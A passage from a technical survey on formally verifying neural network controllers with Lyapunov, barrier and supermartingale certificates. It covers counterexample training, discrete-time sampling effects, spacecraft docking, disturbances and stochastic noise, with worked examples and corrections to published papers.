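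A rigorous program rounds outward, meaning it rounds the lower end of every range down and the upper end up. The hand calculation above did this. Liu suggests exact fractions and outward-rounded norms for the constants near the equilibrium, where the margins are smallest. Software for graphics processors generally rounds to the nearest representable number. An upper bound of −0.3 on V̇ from such software is safe in practice, but a bound of −10⁻⁸ could be negative only because of rounding. Requiring V̇ ≤ −ε, with ε well above the accumulated rounding error, protects against this.

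### Retraining on counterexamples

When the check fails, the violating state is useful. Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced a loop based on this idea in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), which trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together:

1. Train both networks on a set of sampled states.
2. Search the domain for a state that violates the conditions.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the training set and return to step 1.
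4. If a solver proves that no such state exists, stop.

The loop may never end. Running a solver in every round is also slow, so later work first runs a faster search. This search, *projected gradient descent*, starts from many random states, moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, and pushes it back into the domain if it leaves. The solver runs only when the search finds no violation. Hu and colleagues start 30% of their searches close to the edge of the excluded ball, because verification tends to fail there.

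The success of a counterexample loop can depend on the networks it starts with. In the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, a first stage estimates the set of states from which trajectories return to the goal, and trains on states both inside and outside the current estimate. For the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, that set fills less than 1% of the domain, so random samples would nearly all miss it. None of the cart-pole runs succeeded with the counterexample loop alone. With the first stage alone, all sampled trajectories converged in every run, but the gradient search still found violations in each one. Every run that used both stages ended in a formal proof.

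Training can also use the verifier's bounds. They are differentiable functions of the weights, so training can push the bound for a whole box below zero instead of correcting one state at a time. The tutorial reports that, for a drone in a vertical plane, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained with the counterexample loop.

The goal may not be an equilibrium under the trained controller. Li and colleagues found that the published code for *Neural Lyapunov Control* forces the command to be zero at the goal in a path-following task that requires a nonzero steering command there, so the goal is not an equilibrium. They found the same defect in every published controller they tested from a 2024 paper by Wang and Fazlyab. In one, the command at the goal was 0.37 instead of 0, where the permitted range was presumably similar to the limit of 1 that Li and colleagues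 used. A check that leaves out a neighbourhood of the goal can miss this error. Li and colleagues prevent it by building the correct command at the goal into the controller's formula.

### A controller that nobody may change

The loop adjusts the controller until the proof succeeds, so it doesn't help a regulator who receives a finished controller from a manufacturer. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) addresses this case by searching for a forward-invariant set without a Lyapunov function. α,β-CROWN can check directly whether one step of the closed-loop system maps a box into itself. But most invariant sets aren't boxes, so Song and colleagues train an invertible network to change the coordinates. The invariant set may be a box in the new coordinates, and mapping that box back gives a curved set in the original ones.

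Training changes only the coordinates, not the controller. The paper reports success on all 45 test systems, while a method adapted from joint training found no invariant set for any of them. An invariant set can prove that the system is safe, but not that it reaches its goal.

### How large a system can the software verify?

The first five rows of the table come from the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, and the last two from Liu. Sizes are areas or volumes in the units of the state variables, averaged over five training runs. Each time is for a single example.

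| System | State variables | Verified region | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | area 58 | 10.9 hours | 3.9 seconds |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | area 1,169 | 28 minutes | 3.9 seconds |
| Path following, wide steering range | 2 | area 122 | 114 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | volume 306 | no answer | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | invariance of V ≤ 0.2 only | none reported | 58 hours |
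| Two connected generators | 2 | a sublevel set within [−2, 3] × [−3, 1.5] | 17 minutes | 20 seconds |
| System with cubic leading terms | 2 | a sublevel set within [−1.5, 1.5]² | 6 minutes | 53 seconds |

Li and colleagues put the speedup over dReal at a factor of 40 to 10,000, but their own times for the path-following task in the table give a factor of only 30. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since Liu ran dReal as 48 parallel jobs and α,β-CROWN on a high-end graphics processor.

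The cart-pole is the largest of these systems with a formal proof of both invariance and entry. It has two more state variables than the Van der Pol oscillator, but verification took about 20,000 times as long. For the drone, the program checked a band of V values only 10⁻⁵ wide, just above 0.2. This proves that trajectories can't leave the set V ≤ 0.2, but it doesn't prove that they approach the goal.

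For systems larger than this, the evidence comes from sampling. A strong gradient search found no violation for the drone's full certificate or for two other aircraft models with six state variables, but the search doesn't cover every state. Liu tested a system with ten state variables at about a million random states. About half were in the sublevel set, and all of those satisfied the decrease condition with a margin. Liu calls this numerical evidence, not a certificate. A grid of a million points in ten dimensions has only about four points per axis.

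The largest example is a drone in three dimensions, with twelve state variables. Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories from the candidate set, and all of them converged to the goal. But longer gradient searches often still found states where V increases. The controller may well work, but V is not a valid certificate for it if any of these states lie in the band between c₁ and c₂.

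## What changes when the controller acts in discrete steps?

A neural network controller runs on a computer that reads the sensors, computes a command and holds it until the next reading. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, point out that learned controllers often take long enough to compute that control is in effect discrete. The closed-loop system then becomes a *step map* x_{k+1} = G(x_k), where G(x) is the state one step after x. The decrease condition compares V at these two states, usually in one of two forms:

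V(G(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε, or V(G(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

with ε > 0 and κ between 0 and 1. (For a noisy system, the left side becomes the expected value of V at the next step.)

*Step theorem.* Let Ω_c be the set of states in X with V ≤ c, and let 0 < a < c. Suppose that

- V > c at every unsafe state in X;
- the goal set contains every state in X with V ≤ a;
- at every state in Ω_c with V > a, the next state is in X and the chosen decrease condition holds.

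Then every trajectory that starts in Ω_c enters the goal set within the number of steps in the table, and every earlier state x_k is safe.

*Proof.* If x_k is in Ω_c and V(x_k) > a, then x_{k+1} is in X and V(x_{k+1}) < V(x_k) ≤ c. So x_{k+1} is also in Ω_c, which contains no unsafe states. By induction, the trajectory stays in Ω_c for as long as V is above a. Adding up the steps gives V(x_k) ≤ c − kε under the constant decrease and V(x_k) ≤ (1 − κ)^k c under the proportional one. Each bound falls to a by the step given in the table. ∎

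The last column shows the theorem applied to the one-neuron system when the controller holds each command for 0.1 time units. As before, V = x², c = 2.25 and a = 0.01.

| Decrease condition | Steps from level c to level a, rounded up | One-neuron system |
|---|---|---|
| V(G(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε | (c − a)/ε | 1,132 (ε = 0.00198) |
| V(G(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) | ln(c/a)/(−ln(1 − κ)) | 124 (κ = 0.043) |

The trajectory from x = 1.5 takes about 37 steps. Multiplying the two bounds by 0.1 converts them to 113 and 12.4 time units, close to the continuous-time values of 113 and 13.1.

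With discrete steps, the proof needs no comparison theorem or Lipschitz condition, and V doesn't have to be continuous. But checking the boundary of Ω_a is no longer enough to prove that the state stays inside. In continuous time, trajectories can't leave Ω_a if V decreases on its boundary, but a discrete step can go from inside Ω_a to outside without touching the boundary. We therefore have to check that G maps every state in Ω_a back into Ω_a.

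### Holding a command for too long

While the controller holds u fixed, the equation x' = x + u has the solution x(t) = e^t x(0) + (e^t − 1)u. If the controller holds each command for a time Δ, the step map of the one-neuron system is therefore

G(x) = e^Δ x − 2(e^Δ − 1) tanh(x).

Near zero, tanh(x) is almost x, so each step multiplies the state by about 2 − e^Δ. The state shrinks only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so Δ must be below ln 3, or about 1.10 time units. At Δ = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.895. At Δ = 1 it is −0.718, so the state overshoots zero at every step but still gets closer. At Δ = 1.2 it is −1.32, and the equilibrium is unstable.

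The network and the plant are the same in all three cases. The continuous-time certificate is correct, but it doesn't apply to a controller that holds its commands between steps. For any Δ below ln 3, V = x² is still a valid certificate on |x| ≤ 1.5, though proving this requires checking V against G.

When Δ = 1.2, trajectories that start near zero end up alternating between about 0.475 and −0.475. The state then crosses the goal |x| ≤ 0.1 during every step, but it is outside the goal each time the controller takes a reading.

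The step map must also describe the real motion accurately. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses the *forward Euler* method, which moves the state in a straight line at its initial velocity: G(x) = x + ΔF(x). For the one-neuron system, this gives a multiplier of 1 − Δ near zero, which suggests that the controller is stable up to Δ = 2. At Δ = 1.5, V = x² passes every check for the Euler map, although the true multiplier is −2.48. At the paper's experimental step of 0.05, the error would be negligible for this system, since the Euler multiplier is 0.950 and the true one is 0.949.

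### Stepping over the edge of the domain

In continuous time, a trajectory can't leave the verified domain X without passing through its edge, so requiring V > c on the edge was enough. A discrete-time trajectory can jump over the edge, so the same condition is no longer enough, as Wu and colleagues explain in an appendix. For example, let G(x) = x + 3 on X = [−1, 1], and let V be 1 + x² on X and 1/2 on [2, 4], with any continuous function joining the two parts. V decreases by at least 1/2 at every state in X and equals 2 on the edge, so c = 1.5 meets the continuous-time condition, but every trajectory that starts in X leaves it in the first step.

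Ledesma Martin and Pauli choose the level as follows. They take a larger set X_outer that contains X and the next state of every state in X, and compute

c* = the minimum of V over the part of X_outer outside X.

Any level c below c* is then safe. If x is in X with V(x) < c and V decreases there, the next state is in X_outer and has V below c*. V is at least c* in the part of X_outer outside X, so the next state must be in X. In the example, X_outer can be [−1, 4], which gives c* = 1/2. No state in X has V below 1/2, so the method correctly certifies nothing.

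In their proposition, they define the certified set as all states with V < c, including any outside X, and claim that this set lies in X. For an ordinary network this can be false, because V may fall below c again beyond X_outer. Their algorithm avoids the problem by keeping only the states in X. The problem can't arise for two of the network types they test. One is convex in the state, and the other has the form V(x) = ½|g(x) − g(0)|², where the network g is invertible and neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than fixed factors. In both cases the states with V < c form one connected piece around the origin, so they can't extend past the ring between X and the edge of X_outer, where V ≥ c.

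The method can also enlarge the domain without retraining. It verifies the decrease condition on successive rings around X until a check fails, and then recomputes c* for the larger domain.

### Convergence to a small region

Wu and colleagues had already used such an outer set in 2023, when neural certificates for discrete time were rare. An earlier method, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), verified the conditions by mixed-integer programming. It added a weighted sum of absolute values to V, because a ReLU network alone is usually linear near the goal and would be negative on one side of it. Wu and colleagues note that this method assumes the system's dynamics are a neural network. They removed this assumption by bounding the dynamics above and below by linear functions on small boxes.

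Solvers have trouble near the equilibrium in discrete time too, so Wu and colleagues leave out a neighbourhood in which every coordinate is smaller than some ρ. Outside it, they require V to be positive and to fall by more than ε at each step. The trajectory must then enter the neighbourhood within V(x₀)/ε steps, rounded up.

The trajectory may leave the neighbourhood again. Their theorem says that from then on V ≤ Cρ, with

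C = max(L_V, 1) · L_f · max(1, L_π + c₁),

provided that Cρ is below the certified level and that the domain contains every state whose coordinates are at most Cρ. L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller, and c₁ρ bounds the error in the command at the goal. The idea is that one step can carry the state only so far from the neighbourhood, and V has to decrease after that.

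The paper doesn't report C for any trained controller, so the size of the final region is unknown. For its pendulum, ρ is 0.1 and training starts from a linear controller. With that controller's gains, C is at least 9.4, so the general formula allows a coordinate to reach 0.94 after one step out of the neighbourhood. Multiplying out the step map shows that the coordinate can reach at most 0.21. Checking the neighbourhood's states directly would therefore give a much tighter bound than the general formula.

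According to the theorem, the state also ends up as close to the goal as desired if ρ is small enough. The proof keeps V fixed as ρ shrinks, but a V verified for ρ = 0.1 may violate the conditions closer to the goal, so each smaller ρ needs a new check and perhaps new training. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and acknowledge that they therefore don't establish convergence to it. Their invariance proof assumes that V decreases at every state except the origin, so a complete proof must also show that no state in the neighbourhood steps out of the certified set.

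For the pendulum, Wu and colleagues certified an average area of 61 in about 8 seconds of training and verification. With the same training region, Ledesma Martin and Pauli's invertible network reached an average of 132, or 821 after the domain was enlarged, in about four minutes. For a path-following vehicle, the average rose from between 8 and 9 to 13.6. But after the domain was enlarged, a plain quadratic V reached 55.8 on this task, compared with 24.2 for the invertible network.

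For larger systems, Wu and colleagues' certificates cover only small regions of the state space. Their cart-pole region has a volume of 0.021, equal to that of a box extending 0.19 from the goal in each of the four state variables. Li and colleagues' continuous-time certificate for the cart-pole covers a volume of 306, although the set-ups are not identical. According to Ledesma Martin and Pauli, more recent discrete-time methods use bound propagation with branch and bound instead of mixed-integer programming.

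### What happens between samples

The step theorem covers only the states at the sampling times. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) draws its specifications with dots for the control steps and arrows for the continuous motion between them, and a collision can happen during that motion.

Suppose the earlier robot, with the round obstacle centred at (3, 0), drives in a straight line from x to x/10 in each step. Let V be |x|² at free positions and 100 at unsafe ones. Then V(G(x)) = V(x)/100 at every free position, the step theorem applies with c = 36, and the robot reaches the goal from every start in at most two steps. But if it starts at (5, 0), it drives straight through the obstacle. The loop argument that ruled out a continuous-time certificate for this task doesn't rule out this discrete-time certificate, because in the discrete model a loop of starting positions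 can jump across the obstacle.

A bound on the robot's speed makes it possible to prove safety between samples as well. Every moment is within Δ/2 of a sampling time, so if the robot never moves faster than M, it is always within MΔ/2 of a sampled position. It is therefore enough to enlarge the unsafe set by MΔ/2 on all sides and prove that the sampled states avoid the enlarged set.

When the speed changes a lot during a step, the comparison theorem gives a more precise bound. Let s = |f(x_k, u_k)| be the speed at the sampling time, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of f in the state while u is fixed. The distance D(t) from x_k grows at a rate of at most s + LD, and therefore

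D(t) ≤ (s/L)(e^{Lt} − 1).

For the one-neuron system, L is 1 and s is at most 0.533 for |x| ≤ 1.5. With Δ = 0.1, the state moves at most 0.056 between samples. If |x| ≤ 1.5 at every sample, |x| stays below 1.56 at all times, well short of the unsafe set at 1.8.

### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, apply discrete-time certificates to a spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state is the craft's velocity and its position in a plane relative to the target. The craft has a mass of 12 kilograms, and the controller sets a thrust of up to 1 newton in either direction along each axis. The craft has to come within 0.5 metres of the target, and at a distance of d metres its speed must not exceed 0.2 + 0.002054d metres per second.

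They first trained controllers by *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. In 4,000 simulated runs per network, all but the smallest network docked at least 99% of the time. Safety was much less reliable. A network with two layers of 64 neurons kept to the speed limit in every run, but one with two layers of 200 did so in 92% of runs, and one with two layers of 32 in only 5%. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, so a verifier that followed the trajectories directly would have to handle 50 or more copies of the network at once.

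A certificate needs only one step at a time. For constants α > β and ε > 0, the conditions are

- V ≤ β at every initial state;
- V(x) − V(G(x)) ≥ ε at every state outside the goal set with V(x) ≤ β;
- V ≥ α at every unsafe state.

If V is never below ψ, the craft enters the goal set within (β − ψ)/ε steps. The unsafe set includes every position outside a square around the target, so a step that left the verified domain would end in a state where V ≥ α. The decrease condition rules this out, so the proof needs no outer set.

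A network has difficulty learning a function that is low on the whole goal set and high on the whole unsafe set. Mandal and colleagues therefore filter the network's output by fixing V at −10 on the goal set and 1.2 on the unsafe set, and using the output only elsewhere. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically. The verifier still has to check the initial states. It also has to check that, from every state outside both sets with V ≤ β, the next state is outside the unsafe set and either is in the goal set or has a V lower by at least ε. The filtered V jumps at the edges of the two sets, which would invalidate the comparison argument in continuous time but not in discrete time.

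The verifier is Marabou, which decides exactly whether a piecewise-linear network can violate a given condition. It suits this problem because, with thrust held constant during each step, the next position and velocity are linear functions of the current ones and the thrust. Only the speed limit is nonlinear, and a slightly stricter piecewise-linear limit replaces it. The printed formulas for the next position and velocity contain misprints, since they don't return the current state for a step of length zero. The code is presumably correct, because a controller could hardly dock under the printed formulas. The controller has two layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and the certificate has two layers of 30. Both networks are retrained on states near the violations that Marabou finds, so the proof applies to the retrained controller, not the one that reinforcement learning produced.

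Several trained controllers, each with its own certificate, together cover a larger region. Controller 0 brings the craft from a small square of starting positions to the true goal. Controller 1 starts from a larger square, and its goal set is the true goal plus the states where certificate 0 guarantees success, which are those with V₀ ≤ β₀ outside controller 0's unsafe set. Each further controller extends the region in the same way. In flight, a switch selects the lowest-numbered controller whose starting square contains the initial position, then hands over to the next lower one whenever the craft enters the current controller's goal set. Each check involves only one earlier certificate, so it doesn't get harder as the chain gets longer.

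The table shows how many of five runs succeeded within the 12-hour limit and the average time of the successful runs. The first column gives the largest starting distance from the target along each axis. The craft always starts at rest.

| Start within | Plain certificate | Filtered | Filtered and composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 of 5, 3.0 hours | 5 of 5, 1.4 hours | not needed |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.9 hours | not needed |
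| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, 1.8 hours | 5 of 5, 2.6 hours (2 stages) |
| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.8 hours (2 stages) |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 2.7 hours (3 stages) |
| 11 m | not tried | not tried | 5 of 5, 7.7 hours (5 stages) |

The last column makes composition look somewhat faster and more reliable than it is. Its success counts cover only the final stage, and its times include only the fastest run of each earlier stage. The chains for 4, 5 and 11 metres all begin with the 3-metre certificate, which three of five runs failed to produce. For the largest region, Mandal and colleagues report a time of 5.7 hours, which is the sum of the fastest runs at all five stages. Even so, composition extended the certified region from a square 6 metres wide to one 22 metres wide.

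The certificates prove that the craft arrives, but their time bound is too loose to be useful. With β = 1, ε = 10⁻⁷ and V = −10 on the goal set, the formula gives a bound of at least 110 million steps per stage. This is about three and a half years at one second per step, the length Akinwande and colleagues use for this benchmark, while the simulated craft dock in about a minute. Training aimed for a decrease of 10⁻⁴ per step. If Marabou had confirmed that value, the bound would be a thousand times smaller, or about 30 hours.

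The decrease condition doesn't apply inside the goal set, as in the reach-while-avoid certificate of Edwards and colleagues, so the craft could still become unsafe after arriving. Mandal and colleagues define the task so that the craft must stay safe after it arrives, but this gap doesn't matter if the craft latches on at arrival.

The motion between samples also matters little here. With constant thrust the velocity changes almost linearly, so a craft that obeys the speed limit at both ends of a one-second step exceeds it in between by less than 0.001 metres per second, if at all.

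### Other proofs for the docking task

The verified problem is much smaller than the original benchmark, in which the craft starts up to 150 metres away and the network has two layers of 256 tanh neurons. The group has also tried other methods, including *k-induction*, which for this task could mean showing that from any state the craft gets closer to its target within k steps. In the certificate paper this failed for small k, because near the axes the craft needs elaborate manoeuvres before it can dock. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, did prove docking by k-induction, for a controller rewarded for reducing the sum of the craft's distances along the two axes, the quantity the induction uses. Their attempts to compute all reachable states failed. When they divided the state space into cells, for example, slow-moving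 states near the target produced apparent cycles even for controllers that do dock.

Akinwande and colleagues, who include a member of the docking group, return to a controller with two layers of 256 tanh neurons. They consider only 40 steps, and the smaller networks took more than that on average to dock.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) verifies the reach-while-avoid property of Mandal and colleagues without a certificate. The method computes sets that contain every possible state after each step, and it took more than 850 steps for all of them to converge to the goal region. This gives a far more useful time bound than 110 million steps. The method also changes the controller where the proof fails. One controller had been safe in every simulation but needed changes in five cells of its policy. Another was certified for its starting region without any changes,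 although it had failed in some simulations outside that region.

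## What if the model is wrong or the system is noisy?

The theorems so far assume that F gives the exact velocity of the real system. In practice the model is slightly wrong, sensors misread the state, and wind or friction alters the motion. Suppose the true system is x' = F(x) + d(t), where the *disturbance* d(t) is unknown but never exceeds some number D in size.

For the one-neuron system, let D = 0.05. This covers a sensor error of up to 0.025, because the slope of tanh is at most 1, so the command −2 tanh(x) changes by at most twice the error. Alternatively, it covers a plant that is really x' = 1.03x + u, since this differs from the model by at most 0.045 for |x| ≤ 1.5.

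### Disturbances of bounded size

The disturbance adds ∇V · d to the derivative along trajectories, and this term is at most D|∇V|. If |∇V| ≤ M on Ω_c, the condition V̇ ≤ −λV becomes

V̇ ≤ −λV + γ, with γ = DM.

The comparison equation z' = −λz + γ has the solution

z(t) = γ/λ + (z(0) − γ/λ)e^(−λt).

This bound tends to γ/λ instead of zero. When V is below γ/λ, the inequality allows it to rise, so it does not guarantee that V gets closer to zero. For example, the system x' = −λx + γ, with V = x and x ≥ 0, satisfies the inequality with equality, and V converges to γ/λ.

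The set Ω_c remains forward-invariant if c ≥ γ/λ. For c > γ/λ, V̇ is negative at the level c and the exit argument works as before. For c = γ/λ, the inequality must also hold just outside Ω_c. If the goal contains the sublevel set of some a > γ/λ, the trajectory enters it within

T = (1/λ) ln((c − γ/λ)/(a − γ/λ)).

As a approaches γ/λ, T grows without limit. (In discrete time, V(G(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + γ leads to the level γ/κ in the same way.)

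In the example with V = x², the gradient is at most 3, so γ = 0.15. With λ = 0.413, γ/λ is 0.363, and the proof only guarantees that the state gets down to |x| ≈ 0.60. V = |x| gives a tighter bound because its slope has magnitude 1 everywhere except at zero. It satisfies V̇ ≤ −0.207V + 0.05, which gives |x| ≈ 0.24. This proves that the trajectory enters |x| ≤ 0.3 within about 15 time units, but not that it reaches the goal |x| ≤ 0.1.

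The controller itself does reach the goal. At a state x > 0, the system moves toward zero at speed 2 tanh(x) − x, and the disturbance can cancel at most 0.05 of this. So it is enough to check that

2 tanh(x) − x > 0.05 for 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1.5.

The left side is concave, so its minimum is at one of the endpoints, where its values are 0.099 and 0.310. The distance |x| therefore shrinks at a rate of at least 0.049, and the state enters |x| ≤ 0.1 within 28.4 time units. Integrating the reciprocal of the speed, as in the entry theorem, lowers this bound to 4.8, compared with 3.9 without a disturbance.

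The first proof fails because it uses a uniform rate λ. The rate 0.207 comes from |x| = 1.5, where the controller is weakest relative to the distance from the goal. At |x| = 0.1, this rate gives a speed of 0.021, but the true speed is 0.099. A disturbance matters most close to the goal, where a uniform rate can underestimate the controller's speed by the largest factor. It is better to put the disturbance into the inequality and check V̇ < 0 for every state and every allowed d. Since V̇ is linear in d, a verifier needs to check only the extreme values, here 0.05 and −0.05.

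The same check shows how much error the system can tolerate. Trajectories are guaranteed to enter the goal for any D below 0.099, and to stay in |x| ≤ 1.5 for any D below 0.31. The earlier training error, which added 0.1 to the command, was just over the limit for entry.

### Uncertain parameters

If we know the source of an error, such as an unknown mass, we can use that information instead of treating the error as an arbitrary push. Dawson and colleagues (2021) let the dynamics depend on parameters θ that lie in the *convex hull* of a few scenarios θ₁, …, θₙ. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the scenarios, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

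The robust theorem requires V̇ ≤ −λV only in the scenarios. It assumes that the dynamics are affine in θ (a constant plus a linear term), so for a fixed state and command, V̇ + λV is affine in θ too. If θ is a weighted average of the scenarios, V̇ + λV is the same weighted average of its values in the scenarios. Those values are all at most zero, so their average is too. The condition therefore holds for every θ in the hull, and the basic theorem applies, given its extra assumptions.

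If each of r parameters lies in an interval, there are 2^r corner scenarios. Because the same V works for all of them, the proof still holds if the parameters change while the system runs. However, such a V may not exist, even when each fixed θ has its own certificate.

Checking the corners can fail when the dynamics aren't affine in θ. Take

x' = (8θ(1 − θ) − 1)x, with θ between 0 and 1.

At both ends of the interval the system is x' = −x, which is stable, but at θ = 1/2 it is x' = x, which is unstable. A change of variable sometimes helps. For example, mass usually enters the dynamics as 1/m, so Dawson and colleagues use 1/m as the parameter.

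The command must also be the same in all scenarios, because the controller doesn't know θ. Their theorem requires this, but their definition of a robust certificate, as printed, requires only that each scenario have a suitable command. For x' = θu with scenarios θ = 1 and θ = −1, each scenario has a command that lowers V = x². But any command that lowers V in one scenario raises it in the other, and at θ = 0, which lies in the hull, no command has any effect.

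Their car-following task has a different problem. The uncertain parameter is the turning rate of the path, between −1.5 and 1.5. The steering angle is zero at the goal state, so on a curved path the heading error starts to change whatever the command is, and the goal is not an equilibrium. If V̇ ≤ −λV held everywhere, a trajectory starting at the goal, where V = 0, would have to stay there. The car can't stay there on a curved path, so no amount of training can produce a valid certificate for this task. The authors found violations near the goal and suspected this cause. In their simulations, the car leaves the goal and settles at a roughly constant error, which a certificate that excludes a neighbourhood of the goal could describe.

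### Certificates without a model

Sometimes the only information about a system is a collection of recorded runs. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a certificate on such runs for a system that moves in discrete steps. To prove that the system reaches its goal within T steps, they require that

- V ≤ 0 on the initial set;
- V > −δ at every state of the domain outside the goal, and V > 0 outside the domain;
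- until V first reaches −δ, each step lowers V by more than (s + δ)/T, where s is the largest value of V on the initial set.

δ is large enough that −δ is below every starting value of V. This is the constant-decrease condition of the step theorem, with the rate chosen so that V falls to −δ, and the system reaches the goal, within T steps. The condition for safety alone lets V rise at each step by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest initial value and its lowest unsafe value.

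Without a model, we can't check that V decreases at every state, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose we train V on recorded runs from N randomly drawn starting states. With confidence 1 − β over this draw, a new run violates the conditions with probability at most ε, provided its starting state comes from the same distribution. Here β is the chance that the training runs were too unrepresentative for this bound to hold.

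The value of ε depends on the size of a *compression set*, a subset of the runs from which the algorithm would have produced the same certificate. If a few runs determine V, the others serve almost as independent tests, and ε is small.

The next table gives the results for a system with two state variables, using N = 1,000, T = 100 and β = 10⁻⁵. The results in the last column come from counting the runs that fail, without a certificate.

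| Property | Bound ε with a certificate | Time to compute it | Bound ε from direct testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 2.6% | 4.4 hours | 1.1% |
| Stays safe | 4.4% | 2.1 hours | 1.1% |
| Reach-while-avoid | 3.5% | 4.1 hours | 1.1% |

Direct testing takes a few seconds and gives a better bound. If none of the N runs fails, the bound ε solves (1 − ε)^N = β, which gives ε = 0.0114. The gap is wider for a system that is unsafe from some starts, where the bound is 38.7% with a certificate and 3.8% with direct testing, and about 1.3% of runs actually failed. Finding a certificate takes more work, but it also produces the function V, which Rickard and colleagues hope to use for designing controllers.

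The training also checks less than the conditions require. The program checks that V is positive on the border of the domain and nowhere else, so a system that can step over the border could leave the domain even when all the tested conditions hold.

Using samples to guarantee every run takes many more of them. Rickard and colleagues tried an earlier method that does this using Lipschitz constants. It took 257,149 samples for a motor with two state variables. For a system with four state variables, even 10¹⁹ samples would have given a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰.

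### Random noise

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no bound D covers it. The usual model is a *stochastic differential equation*,

dx = F(x) dt + g(x) dW,

where W is *Brownian motion*. Over a time h, W changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance h, independently of the past. Its paths are too jagged to have a derivative, so V(x(t)) has no V̇, but the average rate of change still exists.

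For V = x² with one state variable, a small move Δ changes V by 2xΔ + Δ². Over a short time h, Δ has mean F·h and variance g²h, so V changes on average by about (2xF + g²)h. The noise adds g², even though it pushes equally in both directions. In general the expected rate is

𝒜V = ∇V · F + ½ Σ (g gᵀ)ᵢⱼ ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ,

with the sum over all i and j. The operator 𝒜 is called the *generator*. It contains second derivatives, so ReLU certificates are unsuitable and researchers use smooth neurons.

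The comparison argument now becomes an argument about averages. A *supermartingale* is a random process whose expected future value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use the following conditions on a compact domain whose border is part of the unsafe set:

- V ≥ 0 everywhere, V ≤ 1 on the initial set and V ≥ β on the unsafe set;
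- 𝒜V < 0 at every state outside the goal and the unsafe set, including the edges of this region.

Here β is a level of V, unrelated to the β of the sampling guarantee. We stop the process at the time ψ when it first enters the goal or the unsafe set. Since 𝒜V is continuous and the region is compact, 𝒜V ≤ −ζ there for some ζ > 0. So the expected value of V at the earlier of t and ψ is at most V(x(0)) minus ζ times the expected time elapsed. V can't be negative, so the expected value of ψ is at most V(x(0))/ζ, and the process stops with probability one.

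Let p be the probability that it stops in the unsafe set. V is at least β there and at least zero in the goal, so its expected value at the end is at least βp. But this expected value is at most V(x(0)) ≤ 1. Therefore p ≤ 1/β, and the process reaches the goal safely with probability at least

1 − 1/β.

For a particular starting state x(0), the same calculation gives 1 − V(x(0))/β. Xia and Cosner (2026) prove this version in *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, with conditions only where V < β. They also extend it to systems with random impacts, where V must not rise on average across an impact. In their simulations of a dribbled ball, overriding commands that break this rule cut collisions from 68 to zero in 200 runs.

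The choice of V strongly affects the bound. Add noise with g = 0.1 to the one-neuron system. With V = x², 𝒜V = V̇ + 0.01, which is negative for 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.8. A start at 1.5 then has a guaranteed probability of only 1 − 2.25/3.24, or 31%, of reaching the goal before |x| = 1.8. Now take V = e^(5x²), for which

𝒜V = 5e^(5x²) (2x² − 4x tanh(x) + 0.01 + 0.1x²).

This is also negative on the whole range, though only barely at 1.8. The ratio of V at 1.5 to V at 1.8 is e^(−4.95), so the guaranteed probability rises to 99.3%. A steep V helps because the bound depends on how much higher V is at the unsafe states than at the start.

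### Why expected decrease does not ensure arrival

The proof used compactness to obtain the fixed rate ζ. Without it, 𝒜V < 0 is too weak. Consider a particle that diffuses in three-dimensional space with no drift (dx = dW), with the ball |x| ≤ 1 as its goal. For V = 1/√|x|,

𝒜V = −|x|^(−5/2)/8,

which is negative everywhere outside the ball. Yet a particle that starts at distance 2 reaches the ball with probability only 1/2. Otherwise it drifts off to infinity, where V tends to zero.

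*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) requires 𝒜V ≤ −ζ(t), where ζ is positive and its integral over all time is infinite. If the process had a probability q > 0 of never stopping, the expected value of V would fall by at least q times the integral of ζ and eventually drop below zero, which is impossible because V is nonnegative. A rate of 1/(1 + t) is therefore enough, but e^(−t) is not, because its integral is finite.

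They also claim a bound on the probability of staying in the goal forever. It uses two levels inside the goal, α_S < β_S, and requires V to decrease on average where V is above α_S. The claimed probability is 1 − α_S/β_S. This is false as stated, because nothing restricts the process below α_S. It can return to that level again and again, and each return is a new chance to climb out. An example is

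dx = (2 tanh(x) − x) dt + 0.5x dW, V = x²,

with the goal |x| ≤ 4, α_S = 6 and β_S = 15. The conditions hold and promise a probability of 60%. But a state that starts at a positive x keeps wandering over all positive values, so it leaves the goal sooner or later with probability one. The bound becomes correct if V also doesn't increase on average below α_S. With constant noise in every direction, no certificate can help, because the state eventually leaves every bounded set.

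### Progress with positive probability

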